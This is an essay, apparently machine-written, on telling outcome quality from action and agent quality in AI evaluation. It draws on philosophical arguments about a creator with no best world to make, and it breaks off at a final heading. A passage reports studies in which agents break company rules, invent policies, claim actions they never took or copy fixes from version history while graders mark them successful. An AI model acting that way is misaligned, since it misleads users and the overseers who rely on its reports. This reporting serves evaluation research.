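# Distinguishing outcome quality from agent quality when evaluating AI systems

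## Outcomes, actions and agents as things to evaluate

Evaluating an agent, human or machine, means judging the outcome of its work, its actions, or how good an agent it is. These three judgements often agree, and people move from one to the next without noticing. For example, they infer from a bridge's collapse that the engineer made a mistake, and from the mistake that she is a poor engineer. Each inference needs an argument to support it. Philosophers have long disputed both, mostly in a debate about whether a perfect creator could make a world when a better one was possible. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the same two inferences whenever they judge how good a system is by its results.

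Suppose two AI agents each attempt the same task once. The first succeeds on 70% of its attempts and the second on 60%. If the attempts are independent, the weaker agent succeeds while the stronger one fails in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of pairs of attempts. The reverse happens in 28%, both succeed in 42%, and both fail in 12%. When only one agent succeeds, an observer who judges that agent to be better will therefore be wrong in 18 of every 46 cases, or about 39% of the time.

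In those 18% of pairs, the weaker agent produced the better result. Its lower success rate does not make that result any worse, because the task was still done. The first agent is still the better system for this task, and one failed attempt does not change by how much. Conduct is a third thing to evaluate, and a pass or fail is weak evidence of how good it was. The stronger agent may have worked carefully and failed because a tool was broken, or it may have done something foolish that it seldom does.

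Reversals of this kind occur in published tests. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in real business software, reports three attempts per model at one workflow. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two attempts and 0.70 on its third. Qwen would rank far ahead if only the first attempts were counted, and far behind if only the third were.

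### From trained weights to a score

The same AI agent can do well at one attempt and badly at the next. An agent of this kind is usually built around a large language model, which is a learned system. A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that a training process has set, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. In an ordinary test, the model's weights stay the same from one attempt to the next.

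Suppose a model has to fix a bug, as in SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used set of 500 reported bugs in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A token that leads towards opening the failing test might get 0.6, one that leads towards searching the code might get 0.3, and thousands of others would share the rest. A learned system's policy is its rule for turning inputs into probabilities of outputs, and its weights determine that rule.

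In sampling, the software draws one token according to the table of probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the computation again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes chance from the draw. In practice, the outputs still vary because of the computing service rather than the task.

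The text that comes out may be a request to open a file or run a command. A language model cannot do either. That is the job of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The harness carries out the request, puts the response into the text, and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and the model working together, so the 70% in the opening example belongs to the combination. (Many researchers say "scaffold" for this software and keep "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that administers a test.)

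A run is one attempt by a system at one task, from the first prompt to the last action. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from an international network of public AI institutes, calls this a "trial" and uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe a run as a series of steps. At step *k*, the model receives a context *C<sub>k</sub>*, which holds everything so far, and generates a response *G<sub>k</sub>*. The environment returns *R<sub>k</sub>*, and both are added to the context for step *k* + 1, so each sampled response affects every later one. When the three researchers compared runs of the same agent on the same task, the texts often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then developed into different repair strategies.

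During a run, an agent changes its environment, for example by editing files or making a reservation. Anthropic uses "outcome" only for the final state of that environment, as distinct from what the agent reports about it. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no booking. Here, "outcome" more broadly means everything that results once an agent has acted, whatever caused it, including the traveller arriving at the airport without a seat.

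The grader comes last and turns some part of this into a score. For a bug repair, it is usually a set of automated tests. For a conversation, it may be a person or a second language model with a list of criteria.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, put the whole path into one formula. Write *x* for the task, *y* for a complete run, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weights θ, together with a fixed harness and environment, determine how probable each possible run is, and they write π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) for these probabilities. The agent's chance of success on the task is then

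ρ<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*).

ρ is the average score over every run the agent might produce, weighted by each run's probability. For a given agent, task and grader, ρ is a fixed number, though nobody knows it exactly. Repeating the attempt draws a new *y* but doesn't change ρ. In the example, the 70% is a ρ and the single pass or fail is an *r*. Because ρ describes the agent and *r* describes one run, *r* can be 0 even when ρ is high.

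The 70% and 60% must be the agents' chances of success on the specific task they both attempt. Test results are usually averages over many tasks, and these averages don't determine how often the weaker agent does better than the stronger one. For example, suppose the stronger agent always solves the same seven of ten tasks, and the weaker agent always solves the same six. If those six are all among the seven, the weaker agent never does better. If they include the three that the stronger agent fails, the weaker agent does better on 30% of the tasks, not by chance but because it is the better agent on those three.

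Real agents pass some tasks consistently and others only sometimes. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality index barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. So even when the average is steady, the verdict on half the individual tasks can depend on which attempt someone sees. The average can also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each configuration ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's worst run and its best.

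### Where score, result and conduct part company

Scoring is the last step of an evaluation, and it can misrepresent the outcome even when everything before it has gone well. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked the run as a failure. Another test asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader looked for the file in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and score zero. Graders can also pass inadequate work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench.

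Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark shows what an agent achieved, but only the log, the step-by-step record of the run, can show how. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the cause, or it may have copied the finished repair from the project's version history. The automated tests pass in both cases, so even a correct score doesn't distinguish them.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to count how often a good result hides poor conduct. They ran three models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, four times per task, and examined the runs that the benchmark had marked as successes. They classed a success as "corrupt" if the agent had, for example, broken a company rule, told the customer about a policy that did not exist, or claimed to have done something it had not. Between 27% and 78% of the successes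 were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting.

A single violation anywhere in a conversation disqualified it, so that range counts a small misstatement of policy the same as an unauthorized refund. The judge was also GPT-5, one of the three language models under test. Cao and colleagues did review 131 cases by hand, and they found faults in the benchmark itself, including a few successes that happened only because the simulated customer misbehaved. The exact percentages could well shift under a different judge, but it seems much safer to conclude that a large share of successes involved some breach of procedure.

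An agent's conduct and its results are related. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores each step of a run on qualities such as whether the agent kept to its goal and whether it checked its work. Process quality correlated with success at *r* = 0.466, so on a straight-line fit one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other (*r*² ≈ 0.22). In one run, which *ClawTrack* calls a "lucky pass", the agent wandered off course for eight turns but still arrived at the right answer. In another, the agent understood the goal and made good use of its information early on, but failed because it never verified what it handed over. A grader that sees only final answers would correctly rank the first run's result above the second's, but that order is at least doubtful as a ranking of conduct.

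### What "quality" may mean

"Better" can mean at least three things. It can mean morally better. It can mean more rational, in that the agent chose well given its aims and what it had reason to believe. Or it can mean more competent, in that the agent does a certain kind of job more skillfully and reliably. An agent can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a burglar who opens a safe in two minutes is competent and possibly rational, but not morally good.

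The arguments about outcomes, actions and agents can be made in each of these senses, provided that the sense stays the same throughout. The philosophical literature is mostly about moral goodness and sometimes about rationality, while tests of AI systems mostly measure competence. An argument that starts from a failed task and concludes that the agent has a bad character has switched from competence to moral goodness.

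Competence also has more than one dimension. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an agent succeeds from how reliable it is. One of its reliability measures is the consistency of an agent's results on repeated attempts. For a task with success rate *p*, this is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The 70% agent scores 0.16 and the 60% agent 0.04. An agent that never succeeds scores 1, because its results are predictable even though they are not useful. Calling one system better therefore means that it is better in a particular respect, at particular tasks.

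None of this requires an AI system to be a moral agent, a being that can do right and wrong and can deserve praise or blame. Engineers use the word "agent" in a less demanding sense. NAAIMES describes an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools, and makes a series of decisions in a loop. An evaluator can measure whether such a system completes 70% of its tasks without deciding whether it could properly be blamed for the other 30%. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, treat reliability as a measurable property of behaviour and set aside the alignment of a system's values.

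Assessing an AI system morally requires more than assessing its outputs, but it may not require that the system be answerable for anything. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a system might have without being answerable for what it does. This ability is still hard to establish. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a paper in *Nature* argues that current tests fall short of proving moral competence because plausible-sounding advice is not enough to show it. The distinction between the quality of a result and the quality of the agent therefore also applies to moral evaluation.

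In the 18 pairs in a hundred where the stronger agent fails and the other succeeds, a better outcome was possible. The stronger agent could have produced it too, since it succeeds on 70% of attempts with the same weights, harness and task. So the better outcome did not require a better agent. Whether it required a better action is less clear, because that depends on whether an unlucky draw from the agent's own policy is something the agent did or something that happened to it. Philosophers have stated the step from outcome to action, and the step from action to agent, as two principles, each of which holds only "other things being equal". For both people and machines, we therefore need to know what must hold before a better possible outcome counts against the action or the agent.

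## Two principles from a better outcome to a better agent

Both principles come from the philosophy of religion, where the agent is God. Many theists believe that God is unsurpassable, meaning that nothing could be better than God in power, knowledge, goodness or rationality. Many also believe that for every world God could create, there is a better one. Since the 1980s several philosophers have argued that these two beliefs contradict each other. If God could always have made a better world, then God could always have acted better, and an agent that could have acted better could have been a better agent.

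### A creator with no best world to make

A "world" in this debate is a complete way things could be, including everything that ever exists or happens. Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, uses contented cows to explain why there may be no best world. Adding one more contented cow to any world, with enough space and fodder for it, seems to produce a better world. Another cow can then be added to that world, and so on without end. *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* discusses two variants, in which God adds another species or makes a dog's toothache slightly less painful.

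The same paper rejects all of these arguments. If God exists, it argues, God would plausibly keep creating people forever and give each of them an everlasting good life. The world would then already contain infinite value, and one more happy person would not improve it. Philosophers who accept this can escape the contradiction by denying that God could have made a better world, without having to question the step from a better world to a better creator.

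Kant already took that step in his lectures on theology, where he said "that will is better which chooses what is better" and inferred that God must have made the best world. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, turned it into an explicit principle, which he called Principle B. If an omniscient (all-knowing) being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a being morally better than it. The better being could be the same creator making a better choice. Principle B does not imply that the creator did anything wrong, because one person can be morally better than another by doing good things that nobody is obliged to do.

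An obvious objection is that nobody can be at fault for failing to make the best world if there is no such world. Rowe agrees, but he faults the creator for making one world when it could have made a better one, which would be true whichever world it chose. He imagines an all-powerful being that surveys an endless series of better and better worlds, picks the first, which contains perhaps one moment of pleasure in some lower animal, and defends its choice by pointing out that no world is best.

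Rowe finds this defence "woefully inadequate", and it is hard to disagree. But the example only shows that some choices are too low for a perfectly good being. Principle B covers every choice in the series, including worlds trillions of steps up, and our reaction to the first world doesn't settle those cases. Rowe regarded Principle B as a necessary truth, but *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) reports that he conceded "we are far from proving" it.

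### P1 and P2

Principle B goes directly from the value of a world to the goodness of its creator. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, pointed out that an earlier version of Rowe's argument ran two claims together at this point, and he separated them. Kraay's wording covers only actions that bring a world about. Without that restriction, his two principles are:

- P1: If the product of an action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the action could have been better.
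- P2: If an agent's action could have been better, then, other things being equal, the agent could have been better.

A "product" is the part of an outcome that is due to the agent's own action. Kraay used "product" and "outcome" interchangeably in 2005, but in *Divine Unsurpassability* (2007) he did not count what free creatures go on to do as part of the product of God's action.

Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, sets out the whole argument as a reductio, which means that it assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. In slightly simplified form, and granting throughout that there is no best world, it runs:

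1. Suppose that there could be a being who is essentially unsurpassable in power, knowledge, goodness and rationality. ("Essentially" means that this being could not have lacked these qualities.)
2. Whatever world this being makes, the product of its action could have been better.
3. So, by P1, its action could have been better.
4. So, by P2, the being could have been better.
5. But an essentially unsurpassable being could not have been better.
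6. So there could not be such a being.

Line 2 restates the assumption that there is no best world, and line 5 is true by definition. The rest of the argument depends on P1 and P2. The argument does not rely on suffering and would work just as well against the creator of a world without pain. For this reason Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, calls it an argument from improvability and distinguishes it from the problem of evil.

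Kraay lists four ways for a theist to respond. The theist can say that there is a best world, insist that the existence of a perfect being is more plausible than P1 and P2 together, stop claiming that God is unsurpassable, or argue against P1 or P2. Only the last response matters for judging other agents, since it concerns the inference from a better outcome to a better agent.

Some attacks on P1 fail because they assume what is in dispute. For example, the philosopher Bruce Langtry objected that a perfect being cannot act better than it does, so making a better world would not be a better action. As Kraay points out, this assumes that a perfect being is possible, which is the claim the argument is meant to refute. But Kraay also thinks that people who use the argument must show that P1 and P2 are plausible, and he does not claim to have proved either. It would therefore be a mistake to apply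 them elsewhere as established results.

One of Kraay's three clarifications is that P1 does not depend on consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action determine how good it is. Someone who thinks that intentions and promises also matter can still accept P1, because the clause "other things being equal" holds those fixed while the product varies.

Kraay's argument also works whether "better" means morally better, as Rowe meant it, or rationally better, the sense that concerned Jordan Howard Sobel, who defended a similar argument.

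To avoid double counting, Kraay also values the product without counting the goodness of the action that produced it. A world contains everything that happens in it, including the act of making it. If the goodness of this act counted towards the goodness of the world, and everything else about the world stayed the same, then the world could be better only if the act were better, and P1 would be trivially true. Similarly, if a meal's score included points for how well the cook worked, we would count her work twice by inferring from a low score that she could have worked better.

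### Leftow's extra premises

Leftow noticed the same gap in Principle B. Its "if" clause is about the value of a product and its "then" clause is about the moral standing of an agent, so there must be unstated premises that connect them. He supplies four, which he numbers (5) to (8). In plainer words:

- (5) If an omniscient being makes a world when it might have made a better one, it knows this.
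- (6) If a being can make a certain world and knowingly does not, there could be another being that makes it, has at least as much power and knowledge, and is morally just like the first being apart from this one act.
- (7) If one being makes a better world than another being does, and nothing else distinguishes their actions morally, then the action that makes the better world is morally better.
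- (8) If two beings are morally alike except that one of them has performed a morally better action, then that being is morally better.

Leftow calls two beings "morally alike" when they have the same virtues and vices to the same degree and their moral records are identical or equivalent. Premise (6) makes the comparison fair by providing a second creator who differs from the first in a single act. Without it, the creator of a better world might also be wiser or more powerful, and we could not tell how much of the difference was due to moral goodness.

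Premise (7) corresponds roughly to P1, and premise (8) to P2. Leftow accepts (5) and finds (6) almost as clear. He objects to (7) with examples of goods that benefit nobody, and to (8) by appealing to moral luck. If either objection succeeds, Principle B loses its support, even though it looked nearly self-evident before anyone listed its premises.

### What has to be equal

A lot depends on Kraay's "other things being equal" and Leftow's "nothing else distinguishes these actions morally", but neither philosopher fully explains what these phrases cover. Rowe comes closer in his reply to another critic, Thomas Morris. There he rules out three different excuses by describing an agent who "knowingly" brings about less good "overall" than it could have through a slightly different action that was "in his power to perform".

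The list below is a reconstruction from Rowe's wording, Leftow's premises and the counterexamples that critics of P1 have proposed. None of these philosophers states it in this form. For a better possible result to count against an action:

1. The difference between the two results must be due to the agent.
2. The better result must have been an option, meaning something that the agent was able to bring about in its situation.
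3. The agent must have been able to tell that it was better.
4. Nothing else may have favoured the lesser result.

Suppose a doctor's patient recovers more slowly than he might have. Perhaps the patient skipped half his pills. Perhaps a faster drug existed but no pharmacy had it, or nobody could have known that he would respond well to it. Or perhaps the doctor had one dose of the faster drug and gave it to someone sicker. In each case the patient could have recovered faster, but this doesn't show that the doctor could have acted better.

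On the simplest view of omnipotence, an omnipotent creator can choose any possible world, and an omniscient creator knows which worlds are better. Philosophers of religion have therefore concentrated on whether a world's value is due to God and whether God might have had a reason to make something less good. Leftow denies that the value is due to God, because free creatures affect it too. With human agents, any of the four conditions can fail.

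The condition that the agent could tell which result was better is a little weaker than Rowe's "knowingly". A doctor who never opens the test results doesn't know that another drug would be better, but that ignorance is hardly an excuse.

The condition about competing reasons can also be abused. Whenever someone describes a good action with a poor product, a defender of P1 could reply that some unspecified reason must have favoured the poor product. P1 would then be impossible to refute, but only because it had become empty. To avoid this, the defender has to name a competing reason that we could recognise before deciding how good the action was.

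### Good reasons for a lesser product

The blog post *No Prime World, and Unsurpassable Being* (2005) gives a simple counterexample to P1. A teacher deliberately makes something imperfect so that her students can improve it or learn what to avoid. She could easily have made a better product, but perhaps nobody could have made one that served the lesson better. How well she did her job therefore does not correspond to how good the product was.

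A defender of P1 can reply that other things were not equal, because the purpose of the lesson favoured the flawed worksheet. She can also reply that the teacher's product is the lesson, not the worksheet, and that a flawless worksheet would have made the lesson worse. Both replies seem right, and both are consistent with P1. But they limit its use, because a school inspector who sees only the worksheet can't infer anything about the teaching without knowing what the worksheet was for.

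The post's second objection is that a better product would have required a different intention, and so would have come from a different action, not a better version of the same one. This is a problem for Kraay's early wording, in which a better product implies that "that action" could have been better. His 2007 wording, "that being's action", is easier to read as a claim that the being could have done something better instead. That is usually what people mean when they ask whether someone could have acted better.

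Kraay develops a related objection from a common response to the problem of evil. God might leave some evils for people to reduce and some goods for people to bring about. Even if we count only God's own contribution, the product could then have been better, because God could have contributed more. But God's action may not have been any worse, because God had a good reason to leave something for others to do.

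Kraay replies that this explains only one respect in which God's product falls short. God could also have made creatures more intelligent or happier, or made more beautiful things. Kraay thinks it reasonable to suppose that at least one of these improvements would have made God's action better overall, even if God was right to leave some things to others.

The same reasoning applies to the teacher. Her reason for planting a mistake in the worksheet does not justify printing the page too faintly to read. A reason for a lesser product excuses only the shortfall it explains, so the action could still have been better even if there was a good reason for one defect.

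Kraay's reply is less secure as a general defence of P1, because it relies on there being some further improvement that the agent had no reason to leave out. This is plausible for an omnipotent creator, who has unlimited time and materials and endless ways to improve a world. But a teacher with twenty minutes to prepare might have a reason for leaving each remaining flaw, even if only that fixing it would have taken time from something more important.

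The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* describes another reason for making a lesser world, proposed by Robert Adams. Adams considers a world where every creature has a life worth living, is at least as happy as it could be in any other world, and would not exist in the best world. He argues that God would wrong nobody by creating these creatures, and might even show them grace, a love that doesn't depend on how much they deserve it. Rowe answers that Adams has shown, at best, that God had no duty to create the best world, and that perfect goodness may require more than doing one's duty.

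Adams also compares God to a man who breeds goldfish when he could have bred cats or dogs, which Adams considers more excellent animals. If the breeder has some reason to prefer goldfish, he is in the same position as the teacher. But he may just think that goldfish are good enough. Choosing an option because it is good enough, when a better one is available, is called satisficing, and it is a more serious challenge to P1. Even if all four conditions held, a satisficer would deny that the breeder acted less well than he could have.

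Langtry defends satisficing for an agent that has to choose from an endless series of better and better options. He argues that, under a correct moral theory, this agent should pick something good enough, because it has to pick something. He concludes that the theory should not also imply that, whatever the agent picks, some other pick would have been a morally better action.

The second step is doubtful. Rowe's distinction between being better and having a duty applies here too, because a theory can permit the agent to pick any good enough world and still rank some permitted picks above others. Langtry's argument also depends on the series having no end. An agent with five options can take the best one, so a theory that ranks all five still leaves it an acceptable choice. His argument therefore gives little support to a breeder choosing between goldfish, cats and dogs.

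Leftow's examples against premise (7) differ in that nothing favours the lesser product. One example compares two worlds that contain no creature able to feel anything and are exactly alike except that a beach in one has an extra grain of sand. Leftow assumes that grains of sand are good, so the world with the extra grain is very slightly better. But nobody receives or enjoys the grain, so a creator who adds it is no more benevolent than one who leaves it out, and Leftow cannot see what other moral virtue adding it would express.

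If Leftow is right, a better product does not always mean a morally better action, even when everything else is equal. This doesn't by itself defeat Rowe's argument against a perfect creator, because Rowe needs only one better world for each world that would reflect better on its maker, such as a world with less suffering. Leftow anticipates this reply and considers a version of (7) about *morally* better worlds, but rejects it too, arguing that moral differences between worlds often consist in what free creatures do.

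Leftow's other example is about two painters who are moral equals. Each finishes a canvas, one canvas has more artistic merit, and both painters destroy their work before anyone sees it. Leftow says it is not at all plausible that one painter is now morally better. But he allows in a note that if both were trying their best, we might infer that one is better at painting or had a better idea.

So we may be able to infer something about the painters' skill from the two canvases, but not about their virtue. Inferring virtue from artistic merit would change the meaning of "better" partway through, so the example does not require a fifth condition. Even an inference to skill needs Leftow's proviso about trying, because the more skilled painter may have produced the weaker canvas while only testing a new pigment.

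## Outcomes the agent does not fully control

A better possible result counts against an action only if the difference between it and the actual result is due to the agent. *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) describes a hypothetical case in which the whole difference is due to chance.

Jove is omnipotent, omniscient and good, and he faces an endless series of better and better worlds. He first discards the unacceptable ones, such as those where some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest in order of goodness, starting with 1 for the worst, and builds a device that selects a number at random and produces the corresponding world. He presses the button and gets world 777. Now suppose an equally powerful creator, Juno, is in his place instead. She builds an exact copy of the device, presses the button and gets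 world 999.

Juno's world is better than Jove's, but the Howard-Snyders deny that this is any reason to think Juno is better than Jove. Both did the same thing, and neither controlled the number. Similarly, sampling can give two runs of one AI agent different results. More generally, factors outside an agent's control can affect how much good she brings about without affecting how good she is.

The Howard-Snyders claim that Jove did nothing wrong and that he could be as good as any being could be, even though his world could have been better. To support the second claim, they have to compare him with creators who behave differently, including one who creates nothing. That creator would still be responsible for a world, one containing only the creator, and they think a world of happy creatures is clearly preferable. They also argue that Jove is no worse than Thor, a creator who picks world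 888 without using a device.

If all this is right, Jove's story looks like a counterexample to P1. His world could have been better, but it is hard to see how his pressing the button could have been a better action, since Juno did exactly the same thing.

### Choosing the lottery

Jove doesn't control which number comes up, but he does decide which worlds to keep and how to choose among them. Kraay treats these as separate decisions, and we can assess both without knowing the result of the draw.

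*The Creation of a Surpassable World* (Yu, 2014) examines Jove's decision about which worlds to keep. If Jove discarded only the worlds that contain no sentient and rational beings, the device could produce a world whose inhabitants suffer so much that they would rather be dead. Even if it happened to produce a world where everyone is happy, Jove would have taken a risk that he could easily have avoided with a stricter rule. One such rule keeps only worlds where, as in Adams's example, every creature has a life worth living that could not have been happier. Under this rule, even world 1, the worst that Jove could draw, is good for everyone in it.

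Leftow sets a similar condition, that a creator would have a good enough reason to start a process it does not control only if it could be satisfied with the worst possible result. No surgeon could meet this condition, since almost any operation can kill the patient. An omnipotent creator can rule out the worst results before starting the process, but people often cannot, so the most we can ask is that they take no more risk than they have reason to.

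Chance also doesn't excuse an agent who knows the result in advance. If Jove knew that his device would produce world 777 and that a slightly different device would produce a better world, then pressing the button would amount to choosing world 777. The Howard-Snyders reply that there may be no truth about what a random device would produce until someone uses it, in which case even an omniscient being couldn't know the result in advance. Kraay accepts this as a reasonable answer.

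Kraay (2008), in *Can God Choose a World at Random?*, criticises Jove's choice of device. For any random procedure, there is another that takes the first procedure's number and adds one. Call Jove's device A and the new device B. B is just as random as A, but whatever number A would give, B would give a better world, for example 778 instead of 777. Jove could have worked this out before using either device, so choosing A is open to criticism even though nobody can criticise him for drawing 777.

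A better lottery doesn't guarantee a better result. Suppose A gives each number from 1 to 1,000 an equal chance, and B draws the same way and then adds one. If one creator uses A and another independently uses B, the creator with B gets the better world 50.05% of the time, the creator with A does 49.85% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 0.10%. So someone who judged the two procedures by comparing one world from each would be wrong almost as often as right, even though B gives a better result than A for every number that could be drawn.

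When the series of worlds is endless, Jove has even more to decide, because under the ordinary rules of probability no device can give every positive whole number the same chance. The chances must add up to 1, but equal chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were above zero. An ordinary device must therefore favour some numbers. One might have a 99% chance of stopping below 1,000, and another a 99% chance of going above a million. Jove would have to choose between them, and that choice would not be a matter of luck. Jeremy Gwiazda avoids this problem by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number. According to Yu, Gwiazda argues that Jove's chance of drawing 888 or lower is infinitesimal, so Jove is almost certain to do better than Thor.

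### Improvements that never end

The Howard-Snyders considered this kind of improvement before Kraay proposed his device. They imagine a creator called Jac, who "halves" the acceptable worlds, throws away the worse part, and only then uses the device. If he has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it again, so he never gets to use the device. Choosing the number of halvings at random would not help, because he would have just as much reason to multiply that number by another random number first.

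Adding one leads to the same problem. If Jove has a reason to replace A with B, he has an equally good reason to replace B with a device that adds two, and so on. A creator who insisted on every available improvement would create nothing, which is far worse than using A.

This gives Jove a good reason to stop somewhere, and it answers the charge that he doesn't care which world he makes. But it doesn't make A as good as B. P1 is about whether a better action was possible, not whether the agent should have kept looking for one. Jove could have used B and then stopped. So Kraay's device seems to show that Jove's action could have been better, even if it would be unreasonable to demand that he keep improving it.

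Kraay goes further, arguing that God could defensibly choose at random only if exactly one randomising procedure were available, which he considers enormously implausible. If there were several, God would need a way to choose among them, and choosing at random would require another randomising procedure, then another to choose that one, and so on. If the procedures were equally good, God would have no reason to pick any particular one, and if they got better without end, God would always have more reason to pick another.

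The Howard-Snyders saw this regress too. They suggest that Jove might pick a device for no particular reason, to avoid creating nothing. They then admit that he could just as well have picked world 777 directly, and that doing so would not have reflected badly on him. If so, Jove is excused because the series of worlds has no end, not because he lacked control. Control still matters to the comparison between Jove and Juno, but the defence of Jove against every other possible creator no longer depends on it.

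### When the choices run out

The Howard-Snyders' worry does not apply to an agent with finitely many options. Suppose there are only 1,000 worlds, and Jove improves his device by adding one to the number it picks whenever he can. The new device gives a better world for 999 of the 1,000 numbers and the same world for the last. After 999 such improvements, the device always produces world 1,000. It cannot be improved further, so the best possible lottery involves no chance.

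More generally, the average result of a lottery can't be better than the best result in it. An agent who knows which option is best and can take it gains nothing by drawing lots, and cannot blame the draw for a poor result. Langtry argues similarly in *God and the Best* that if there are worlds God can make, and God can make none better, then God must make one of them. In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) apply the same thought to rules for discarding worlds. They say that if there are only finitely many suitable rules, we can suppose that Jove uses the highest.

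People seldom have this much control, and often have to choose between lotteries. Consider an ambulance driver with two possible routes. In similar traffic, patients have reached hospital in time on 90% of trips by the first route and 60% by the second. She takes the first, and an accident blocks the road. A colleague takes the second and arrives in time. The driver's result is worse than her colleague's, but she chose the better lottery. If she had taken the second route for no good reason and arrived in time, she would have made a worse choice despite getting a better result.

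So a best lottery can exist when the options are finite, and Kraay's way of assessing the choice is then more useful than it is for Jove. But it is also harder to apply, because device B is better than device A for every number that could come up, and real options are rarely like that. Suppose one drug cures most patients but kills a few, while another relieves everyone's symptoms and cures nobody. The first drug would turn out better for some patients and worse for others. A common way to compare such options is by expected value, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This requires us to say how bad a death is compared with a cure, and two doctors who know the same probabilities could disagree about that, and so about which lottery is best.

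### What free creatures do

Results often depend on other people as well as on chance. Leftow uses this against P1. He says that Rowe and others assume that God completely controls how much good comes of creating a world. Many theists deny this because they believe that people have libertarian freedom, meaning that nothing outside a person, including God, determines what she freely chooses.

Suppose two equally good creators make exactly the same people and put them in the same circumstances. In one world most people tell the truth, and in the other most lie. The first world is morally better, but the creators did nothing differently. If this can happen, a world could have been better even though its creator could not have acted better in making it.

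In reply to the objection that God could have produced the better world by making everyone tell the truth, Leftow argues that this would produce a different kind of good. If God caused a person to tell the truth, and the person was therefore not responsible for it, the morally good thing would be God's act of causing it, not the person's honesty. Leftow adds that even if God and the person caused an act together, two worlds might differ morally only in the aspects of the person's choice for which God gets no credit. In the second part of his article, he concludes that libertarian freedom is enough to block Rowe's argument.

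Kraay replies that Leftow has misidentified the product of God's action. If people have libertarian freedom, then God and people make the world together. God's product is the way the world is before free creatures exist, and the creation of those creatures. What they freely do is the product of their own actions. Kraay roughly compares this to parents, who produce a child but not everything the child later does.

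The outcome is therefore the whole world, and God's product is only part of it. When people lie, the outcome could have been better, but this doesn't show that God's product could have been better. P1 is about the product, so Leftow's example doesn't refute it.

### Where the product ends

Kraay's reply saves P1 from Leftow's example, but it makes P1 harder to use in the argument against a perfect creator. That argument can no longer rely only on there being no best world, because a better world might be better only in what its free creatures do. It now needs the claim that whatever God contributes to a world, God could have contributed something better. Kraay's point about happier and more intelligent creatures makes this plausible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

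It is also unclear what counts as part of an agent's product. Kraay leaves out creatures' free acts because they are outside God's control. In a note he admits that God could have destroyed the creatures or never made them, but he says this kind of control is not relevant. He needs some such restriction because if a product included everything the agent could have prevented, an omnipotent creator's product would be the whole world, and Leftow's example would be a problem again.

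Suppose, however, that parents leave a loaded gun in an unlocked drawer and their teenage son shoots someone. On Kraay's view, the shooting is the son's product, and the parents' product includes the gun in the drawer. This division of responsibility seems fair, but leaving the gun there is bad only because of what someone might do with it. So even if we leave the son's act out of the parents' product, we can't judge that product without considering how he was likely to act.

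The same is true of good results. If 90% of one teacher's pupils pass an exam and only 60% of another's do, and the classes are large and otherwise alike, much of the difference is probably due to the teachers, even though each pupil's effort is still the pupil's own. Leftow himself allows that God might deserve some credit for influencing a choice without determining it.

One solution is for the agent's product to include how likely the agent made each possible result, but not which result occurred. For example, a teacher's product would include her pupils' improved chances of passing, but not whether a particular pupil passed. Applying this solution to a creator requires free choices to have probabilities, which some defenders of libertarian freedom might deny.

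This solution would also give Kraay a simpler answer to the Howard-Snyders. He excludes free acts from God's product because God doesn't control them. Jove doesn't control the number the device picks either, so Kraay could have said that world 777 is not Jove's product. Instead he argues that the device was not the best possible. If we count the lottery but not its result as Jove's product, the two replies become one. Device B was a better lottery, so Jove's product could have been better, and by P1 so could his action.

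So Kraay's reply leaves P1 intact, but much of the difficulty now lies in deciding what counts as the product. As with competing reasons, we have to decide this before judging the action, or P1 becomes empty.

### Two drunk drivers

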